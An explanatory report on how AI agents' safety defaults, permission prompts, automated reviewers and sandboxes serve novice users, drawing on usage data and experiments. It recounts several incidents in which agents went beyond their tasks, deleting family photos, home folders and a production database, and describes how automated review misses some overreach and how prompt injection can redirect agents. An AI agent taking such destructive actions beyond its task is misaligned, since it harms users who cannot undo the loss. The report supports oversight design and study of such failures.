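# Designing AI agent safety defaults for the least sophisticated likely user

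## What counts as a safety default, and who is the least sophisticated likely user?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending email or buying things, as well as producing text. Most agents come with checks on those actions, and most let the user loosen the checks or switch them off. A safety default is the setting for these checks that applies unless the user changes it. The maker can reasonably leave that choice to users if those who switch the checks off are mostly experts who know what they are giving up. But the default and the ease of changing it matter a great deal if the switching is done disproportionately by the people least able to judge the risk.

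During 2026 agents spread from programmers and enthusiasts to the general public. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots, agents within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots had previously required a $100 plan, whose subscribers OpenAI described to reporters as its "power user audience", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, by October 21. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, tested it for a few days and found "very little learning curve". Zuckerberg's figure doesn't measure regular use or skill, but 10 million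 account holders must include a great many people who have never typed a command.

### From request to result

Suppose a shop owner with no programming background asks an agent to tidy her laptop's desktop, which has filled up over the years and holds the only copies of her product photos and customer list. Makers advertise agents for this job. In *Organize files across your desktop*, Anthropic invites people to give Cowork, its agent for everyday computer work, access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away".

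The language model inside an agent produces only text, some of which names actions, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software runs each action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next action, until the model outputs a message that the job is done. On the shop owner's laptop, the agent would list the contents of the desktop, open files with unclear names, create folders, move things into them, and perhaps remove apparent junk. In Anthropic's own demonstration, the request was only to organise the files by their contents. The agent sorted more than 180 items into five folders, but it also removed three junk files and four empty folders.

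These steps carry different risks. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* separates read tools, which let the agent look at content, from write tools, which change something. Opening a photo leaves it intact, but a document or web page may contain planted instructions that redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent moves a photo, the owner has to search for it, and if the agent deletes it, she may not get it back. Because the surrounding software carries out each step the model proposes, a maker can add a check before the step happens.

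| Check | What decides | What it demands of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user, one action at a time | Understand each request, and still be reading carefully at the fiftieth |
| Standing rule | The user, once, for a whole class of later actions | Foresee what the rule will let through |
| Automated review | A second model, one action at a time | Word the task clearly enough to show what she has allowed |
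| Sandbox | A technical boundary around files, networks and accounts | Choose what goes inside the boundary |
| Nothing | No one | Judge the whole task in advance, and repair whatever goes wrong |

The ChatGPT desktop app asks for permission by default. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a trial on ordinary office jobs in which the app asked before writing or editing a file or opening a program, "to an almost irritating level".

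A standing rule replaces many prompts with one decision. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four such rules for connected apps such as an email account: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or, for some individual accounts, allow everything. A rule can allow more than it seems to. A programmer who tires of prompts may tell an agent that it can always run programs written in Python, but those programs can delete files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company treats rules of this kind as permission to run anything and suspends them when its automated review is on.

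In that system, built for the programming agent Claude Code, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. The reviewer is weakest on vague requests. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases from its own employees' sessions in which the agent's actions had gone beyond the task, and the reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, a vague request like "tidy my desktop", and the reviewer took that to cover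 overwriting the project's shared history.

A sandbox works without interpreting anyone's words. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its programming agent, Codex, can by default write only to the folder it is working in and to temporary folders, and has no network access. Everything outside that boundary is safe from a mistaken command, but the shop owner's photos are inside it because the agent's task is to tidy them.

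Makers usually combine several checks. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes how Muse runs in its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, while a separate agent called Sentinel watches for actions the user has not approved. According to *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026), Meta also requires a separate approval prompt for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card.

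Full autonomy is any setting in which the agent acts without asking the user before each action, though automated review or a sandbox may still be running. Bypass mode is full autonomy with no permission prompts and no automated review. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists both for the company's browser agent, as "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". The two look alike to a user who mainly notices that the agent has stopped asking for permission.

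A default also differs from a fixed limit, which no setting removes. The same browser agent, for example, may not make purchases or permanently delete anything in any mode, and Cowork always asks before a permanent deletion. A default differs from advice too, such as the recommendation on Cowork's help page to keep backups, which helps only the people who read the page and act on it. Defaults fall between the two, and companies can change them. Claude Code used to start with permission prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with automated review, and in late October the company began extending that to most of its apps, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The shop owner would therefore get a reviewing model from one company and a stream of questions from another, without having chosen either.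 Many users do choose, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

### Three abilities

To judge the risk of a setting, a user must know what an action does, estimate how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, and be able to recover if it happens. A novice here is a user who cannot reliably tell what an agent's action will do or how to undo it. General computing skill is a poor guide to these abilities, since a person can be a novice at one task and an expert at another.

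The shop owner has a real counterpart in Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. Futurism reproduces a screenshot of the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, on a folder it had treated as empty. The deletion bypassed the Trash, and the standard recovery tools failed. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Davidov got more than 15,000 photos back only because Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature of the company's cloud storage. Futurism calls him a developer, but he still needed help to recover the photos.

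Estimating how likely an agent is to make a mistake is another separate skill. An engineer who knows what deleting a database does can still have no reason to expect an agent to delete one by mistake. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without warning. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that this happened most often when Full access was on and there was neither a sandbox nor automated review. The model would try to set up a temporary folder and delete the user's home folder by mistake. In the same weeks, according to Slashdot, software engineer Bruno Lemos said that the model had deleted his entire production database.

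A good first experience can make the estimate worse. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a user whose sandbox kept getting in the way of creating files, so Full access seemed the obvious fix. It worked for a day. Then about 240 gigabytes disappeared from a drive, and the user at first blamed a Windows display bug for the missing desktop icons. All of these are single cases that people chose to publicise, so they show that a user can have one of the abilities without another, but not how often this happens.

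The shop owner's own mixture is different. She knows better than any engineer how bad the loss of her customer list would be. She has no idea how likely it is, cannot read the command that would cause it, and has no second copy. A programmer looking over her shoulder could explain the command and still not know that a folder called "old2" holds the only pictures of last year's stock. Meanwhile a neighbour who understands no more than she does, but whose laptop copies itself to an external disk every night, could let the same agent loose with little to fear from deletion. (He would still have to worry about email, which no backup can recall.)

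A maker can sometimes supply an ability the user may lack instead of testing for it. When Codex starts, it detects whether the folder is under version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, and read-only access otherwise. The recommendation depends on whether the work can be restored, not on what the user knows.

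### The least sophisticated likely user

The least sophisticated likely user is the least able person the maker should expect to use the product. American debt-collection law has a similar figure, the "least sophisticated consumer". Whom a maker should expect depends on the price, the advertising and how easy it is to begin, and much less on whom the engineers had in mind. OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves and direct from chat apps, is likely to attract users its builders did not have in mind. The software engineer uzyn notes in *Who is OpenClaw for?* that it is marketed to everyone, but running it properly means managing a server program, configuring access keys and auditing add-ons written by strangers. A one-line install command hides most of that work. Anyone who can follow the installation steps is therefore a likely user, but in uzyn's judgement these people often cannot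 understand what they have just granted.

A default designed for the average user may not work for the many people who know much less. The average user of a programming agent is a developer, who can read a command and probably keeps files under version control. A prompt that displays the exact command at least makes sense to a developer, but the shop owner wouldn't understand it. If only one in a hundred of Muse's 10 million account holders were in her position (an assumed share, for illustration), that would be 100,000 people.

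At the other extreme is the least able person imaginable, who approves every request and gives a password to anyone who sends a message requesting it. An agent safe for this person could do little more than look at the desktop and suggest folders. Most buyers would see no point in it, and skilled users would try to bypass its restrictions. Anthropic reports a similar problem at the payroll company Gusto, where fatigue with prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely until the company adopted automated review.

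An agent designed for the shop owner differs from both. It is allowed to move her files, because that is what she wants it to do. It puts anything it discards where she can recover it. If it has to ask her something, it asks in plain terms, for example whether to delete 212 photos, without showing her the command.

### Defaults, gates and liability

One of the three decisions is the safety default, which is the set of checks that protect the shop owner's files on the day she installs the agent.

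Another question is who may change the default. A gate is a condition that a user must meet before a risky setting becomes available, and today's gates are minimal. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable Auto-review or Full access in the settings before either appears in the permissions menu, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. In Claude Code, a user can switch to bypass mode only after starting the program with a special option or editing a settings file, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who can find the setting can pass either gate, even if she has no backup.

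The remaining decision is liability, or who bears the loss once the photos are gone. In its safety guide for Cowork, Anthropic tells users they remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including purchases and tasks that run while they are away. This affects the other two decisions, because a maker that pays nothing for a lost customer list has less reason to spend money on a cautious default or a stricter gate. The shop owner would bear the whole loss but cannot read the command that would cause it.

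## Who turns on full autonomy?

Almost all the public data on who turns off an agent's permission prompts come from one product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The people who have used it most are the most likely to turn them off. This is some evidence against the idea that beginners are especially prone to do so. But long use is not the same as skill, and a fast-growing product can have so many beginners that they account for most unsupervised sessions even if each beginner is fairly cautious.

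### Experience with the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often people let Claude Code run with no manual approval. This is a form of full autonomy, though the published figures don't separate sandboxed sessions from unsandboxed ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions worked this way about 20% of the time. The rate rose gradually with use and was above 40% by 750 sessions.

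At the time, Claude Code asked about each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic points out that part of the rise may come from people configuring the product to their preferences as they get to know it, and part from growing trust. Boredom may also contribute. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Two interviewees said they gave a particular agent more permissions as they gained experience with it. But a third of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

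The most experienced users in Anthropic's data are also unusual. The curve covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The study therefore compares ordinary beginners with extremely heavy users, most of them presumably professional programmers, which makes it a poor guide to how a shop owner who has used an agent twice a week for a year would behave.

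Those heavy users still paid attention to the agent. More experienced people interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.) In Anthropic's interpretation, beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A footnote offers another possible explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

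Interrupting an agent protects against slow failures better than fast ones. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not a command that empties a folder in under a second. The watcher also has to recognise that something is going wrong, and a novice often can't. An experienced user who turns off approval prompts may lose little, though, since most of the 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command when prompted.

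A rising curve doesn't prove that anyone changed their habits, either. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them always switch the prompts off while the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 later quit because the prompts annoy them, 20 of the remaining 50 users run with full autonomy. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone gaining trust or skill. Departures can also lower the rate. A beginner who switches the prompts off, loses a folder and cancels the subscription never becomes a long-term user, so the figures for long-term users leave out some of the people with the worst experience of full autonomy.

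### Skill at the task

How long someone has used an AI model is some evidence of their skill. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that long-standing users of its Claude models attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate, and differences in task, country or model did not explain the gap. But someone with 750 sessions can still be a novice at their current task.

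Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) rates skill directly, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Because the rating is specific to the task, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

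By this measure too, more capable users hand over more work. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of the difference comes from what experts work on and which models they use. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

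A separate survey of delegation had a similar result. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the software company JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers how they had produced the previous month's code. About a quarter of senior developers, and a smaller share of juniors, said agents had written over 80% of it.

Both results measure how much work people hand over, not which permission settings they use or whether they check the work along the way. A chain of 12 actions can come from a user who approved 12 requests one by one or from a user who turned requests off.

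In its June study, Anthropic also measured how sessions turned out. It called a success verified if the session met the user's goal and left at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to a project. A session hit trouble if it showed clear evidence of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It was abandoned if it hit trouble, failed and produced no code. The rates below compare sessions on similar work.

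| Outcome | Novices | More skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

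The rows on troubled sessions matter most for safety defaults because they relate to a user's ability to recover. Novices abandoned these sessions about three times as often as everyone else. Most of the improvement is between novices and intermediate users, so a working grasp of the task seems to be enough.

Some of the gap may come from the method. Anthropic took both the skill rating and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that goes badly, with the agent repeatedly correcting the user, could itself lower the rating. People who don't use version control or automated tests also leave less verifiable evidence of success. Anthropic did not measure harm either. An abandoned session may only have wasted some of the user's time, and a successful one may have deleted something without anyone noticing yet.

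This scale also doesn't measure how well users can judge the risks of an agent's actions. The study would call the accountant an expert because she knows what the script should do with her ledgers, but she may have no idea what a deletion command would do to the folder that holds them. Her occupation wouldn't show whether she can judge those risks either. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and intermediates.

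### How common the looser settings are

By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users commonly loosened the permission prompts. Anthropic reported on August 7 that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing at least some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

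Many of those rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow Python or a similar program, which in effect allows almost anything. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. Some of them surely understood this, but others probably thought they had allowed only one program, and the count doesn't separate the two groups. The second group would have made an uninformed opt-out, meaning that they left the default without knowing enough to judge whether that was wise.

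The 62% figure is much higher than the 25% of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, partly because it counts users rather than sessions. A person who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts toward the 62% from then on, but may never start a session in bypass mode. Anthropic did not break down either figure by tenure or skill. Still, 62% of users is too many to be a small elite who have studied the risks.

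Temperament probably explains some of the difference between people who loosen the checks and people who don't, and a novice can be as tolerant of risk as an expert. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which autonomy varied far more between developers than between kinds of work. It also cites an earlier survey at Microsoft, in which developers with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy.

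### "Disproportionately" and "mostly"

Newcomers can be less likely than veterans to turn on full autonomy and still account for most of the sessions that use it. Suppose newcomers run 80% of an agent's sessions and veterans run 20%. If newcomers choose full autonomy in 20% of their sessions and veterans in 40%, roughly the rates in Anthropic's February study, then newcomers account for two-thirds of the fully autonomous sessions.

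| Out of 100 sessions | Newcomers | Veterans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rate of full autonomy | 20% | 40% | 24% |
| Full-autonomy sessions | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Share of full-autonomy sessions | 67% | 33% | 100% |

Newcomers run 80% of all sessions but two thirds of the full-autonomy sessions (0.16 of 0.24). Veterans therefore switch the prompts off disproportionately often, even though most sessions without prompts are newcomers'. The same distinction applies to novices and experts. The people who opt out are "disproportionately novices" if novices make up a larger share of them than of all users, and "mostly novices" if novices make up more than half of them.

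If newcomers run a share *n* of all sessions and veterans are twice as likely as newcomers to choose full autonomy, newcomers run *n* / (2 − *n*) of the full-autonomy sessions. That is more than half whenever *n* is more than two thirds, whether newcomers choose full autonomy in 20% of their sessions or 2%.

The 80/20 split is invented, because Anthropic has not published the real one. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so at least half of its users in mid-February had joined within the previous few weeks. These newer users may have run less than half of the sessions, because heavy users run so many. The example's overall rate of 24% is close to the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode in the August figures, but this is not evidence for the split, because the dates and measures differ.

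Newcomers make up an even larger share of the people who use full autonomy than of the sessions that use it. If each newcomer runs 10 sessions a month and each veteran runs 40, then 1,000 sessions split 80/20 between the two groups come from 80 newcomers and five veterans. Each veteran runs 16 sessions a month with full autonomy and each newcomer only two, but newcomers outnumber veterans 16 to one.

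For a maker choosing a default, the share of losses matters more than the share of sessions. If a newcomer's full-autonomy session were three times as likely as a veteran's to end in an irreparable loss, newcomers would suffer six sevenths of those losses in the example above. The ratio of three is an assumption. It is plausible because novices abandon sessions at a higher rate, but that rate doesn't measure how often they lose files.

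### Do people who know less about AI want it more?

As agents spread beyond programmers, the number of novices using them will depend on who wants one. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

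In six of the studies, participants took a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions about AI. The last column below gives the change in receptivity for each extra correct answer, on a five-point scale in studies 2 and 3 and a seven-point scale in studies 4 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI products | No test; receptivity was lower in countries with more AI expertise |
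| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from study 1 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.05 |
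| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the task |

The differences are modest but large enough to matter. In the representative American sample, people who answered ten more questions correctly were about one point less enthusiastic about AI on the seven-point scale.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. When AI does something that seems to need a human quality, such as predicting whether a joke is funny, people who don't know that it works by matching patterns find it more magical, feel more awe and are keener to use it. In study 5, the less knowledgeable participants were keener on AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. The researchers measured participants' knowledge but didn't change it, so the studies can't establish that ignorance causes the enthusiasm.

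Study 7 tested the explanation by varying the task. Some participants considered work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others considered more mechanical work from the same fields, such as checking facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for the first kind of task, while people who knew more were keener on it for the second. Sorting files and running commands are closer to fact-checking than to editorial writing. If the result carries over to agents, better-informed people would be readier to hand over a job like the shop owner's desktop, while a novice may be more drawn to an agent that answers her email in her own voice. This is an extrapolation, since none of the seven studies involved permission settings.

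*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) narrows the claim further by reanalysing the public data from study 3, the only one to ask about past use. It reproduced the overall link, but the link was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and its statistical significance there depended on the control variables. The link was strong for the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps), with each standard deviation of extra AI knowledge going with about a third lower odds of having tried one of them. That pattern is mainly about whether people have tried a tool at all, and much less about how heavily they use it.

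Inouzhe Valdes chose this breakdown after the data were public, and it isn't evidence about the other six studies. If he is right, though, people who know little about AI are especially likely to try unfamiliar AI products, and agents are unfamiliar to most people. Agents would then have more novice users, but that wouldn't show that those novices are especially likely to switch off an agent's checks.

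### Consumer agents

Early use of a real consumer agent differed from what these surveys suggest. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from millions of users of Comet, a web browser by the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can send email and make purchases. People in richer and better-educated countries were more likely to use the agent. Digital technology workers were the largest occupational group among adopters, at 28%. The earliest users were twice as likely to adopt the agent as those who arrived when the browser opened to everyone, and they gave it nine times as many tasks.

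The general public still caught up quickly. The data run from July 9 to October 22, 2025, and Comet became available to everyone on October 2. Those last three weeks account for 60% of the people who adopted the agent and half of the tasks they gave it.

Yang and colleagues broke down use by sign-up date, country and occupation, but not by skill, and they did not report who let the agent act without asking. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published usage data showing how autonomy settings in consumer agents such as Muse, Dots and Cowork vary with users' skill.

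### When the setting stops being a choice

Usage data can reveal a preference only if people had to act to express it. Even the February figures are ambiguous, because a newcomer who kept the prompts may have valued them or may never have found the setting that turns them off.

Since Anthropic made automated review the default on its individual and team plans in August, new users on those plans have had full autonomy from their first session unless they or an administrator change the setting. If Anthropic repeated its February count today, it would probably find much more full autonomy among beginners, but the increase would not be evidence of their appetite for risk. Use of bypass mode is now a better measure of that, because users still have to turn it on deliberately. Even so, some older accounts still have a setting that their owners chose long ago, when the alternative was frequent prompts.

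Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty about programmers with data it already collects. It knows which sessions start in bypass mode, and it has a method for rating a user's skill from the transcript. It has not published how bypass-mode use varies with skill.

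## Can users judge the actions they are asked to approve?

How much protection a user loses by switching off an agent's permission prompts depends on how often people refuse bad requests. If they usually refuse, the loss is large, especially for a novice who can't repair the damage. But if people approve nearly everything, the prompts mostly take up time, and a default that relies on them protects the shop owner less than it seems to. Two experiments published in August 2026 measured the refusal rate, one using everyday errands and people from outside the software industry, the other using programming work and paid professional testers. Both groups approved many of the bad requests.

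### A simulated day of errands

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people much like the shop owner. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through one scripted day, with email and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and travel plans in the evening. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain words, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so nobody had to read a command.

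Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed each action, let eight through and passed the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up travel times, fit none of these kinds and ran automatically.

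| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added extra people to the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the original random sample of 94 gave a similar result.

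The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants chose "ask", which looks like the cautious middle option, for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every action in the script that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the task required. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for that rule. The others could not have known this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

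It is less clear why these people approved so much more at the prompt. Selection explains some of the difference, because anyone firmly opposed to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" and would not see that prompt. But the group blocked less overreach even counting the automatic refusals. Some participants also went against answers they had given before the simulated day, when Yan asked everyone what an agent should do in similar situations. In the own-rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the agent should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

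With automated review, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved almost half of them. When a reviewer passes doubtful actions to the user, its protection depends on how well the user judges them. Claude Code's automated review instead blocks the action itself, and the agent usually looks for a safer route.

Approving overreach is sometimes reasonable. At least 84% of participants in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. With that call excluded, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. In all three groups, participants were least willing to let the agent announce their trip publicly. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found a similar concern among 20 computer science students who were new to agents. The students rated how much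 they wanted OpenClaw to ask before acting on each of five tasks. Emailing a professor scored 4.65 out of 5, and no other task scored above 2.85. All 20 said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent sent the message without their confirmation.

People seem to be most careful about actions that others will see. Nobody else sees a deletion on one's own computer, and in Yan's experiment, between 35% and 59% of the people who saw the prompt approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet that had nothing to do with the trip.

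Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. The people who blocked the least overreach therefore didn't sense that anything was wrong. Yan's simulation put none of the participants' real money or files at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether they would have become more careful after a real loss.

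### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Automated review blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

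The testers also refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that automated review let through. If Anthropic had used both checks, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while automated review stayed steady. People pay less attention to a request after seeing many similar ones that were nearly all harmless. This effect, called habituation, also occurs with browser security warnings. Some of the decline would reflect differences between testers, though, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation is also only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Asking less often might keep people more alert, but even at the early refusal rate, most dangerous commands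 would still get through.

The experiment compares people with automated review well, since both judged the same commands, but it is a poor guide to how often people approve dangerous commands on their own computers. The testers had none of their own files or projects at stake. Some may have assumed the test environment was disposable, in which case approving a destructive command was not very careless. Working programmers reason this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people learn from a mistake. Anthropic did not break the results down by programming skill. It published them to support its decision to make automated review the default.

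Anthropic's usage data point the same way but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be the right response if nearly all the requests are routine. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The contrast suggests that people exercise judgement when asked about the direction of the work, though plans may simply need correcting more often. Users can also compare a plan with what they wanted much more easily than they can a single command.

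Anthropic then examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. People chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because flagged sessions are unusual.

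### Why the two error rates are not comparable

Yan's participants, who had no software background, blocked about 60% of the overreach when they had to approve every action. Anthropic's professional testers refused about 14% of the dangerous commands. The two tasks differed in almost every way, so these rates don't show which group is better at judging actions.

| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
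| Work | Everyday errands | Programming |
| Participant's role | Supervise the agent | Take part in a coding study |
| Bad requests | 7 out of 18 | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others |
| What made them bad | They went beyond the task | They were clearly dangerous |
| What the prompt displayed | A plain description | A command |

How often doubtful requests appear may matter most. A user who meets one every two or three prompts has a reason to keep reading, but after approving 40 harmless commands in a row, a user expects the next one to be harmless too. Real agents probably resemble Anthropic's test more than Yan's in this respect, so people would likely block less than 60% of overreach in daily use.

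The two experiments also count different things as errors. One counts approving $12 travel insurance, which some participants may be happy to have bought, while the other counts approving a command that destroys the user's work, which few people would want.

The wording of the prompt can also change the error rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so the request seemed harmless to anyone who didn't know where the file came from.

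With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests. That fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. A fourth version presented the same facts as the log but summed up what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps. Volunteers approved 24% with that version, although the improvement over the log version could be due to chance.

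Better prompts took longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fourth version. At the slower pace, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%. Half the requests in this experiment were bad, so participants were again probably more alert than they would be in ordinary use.

### How developers decide

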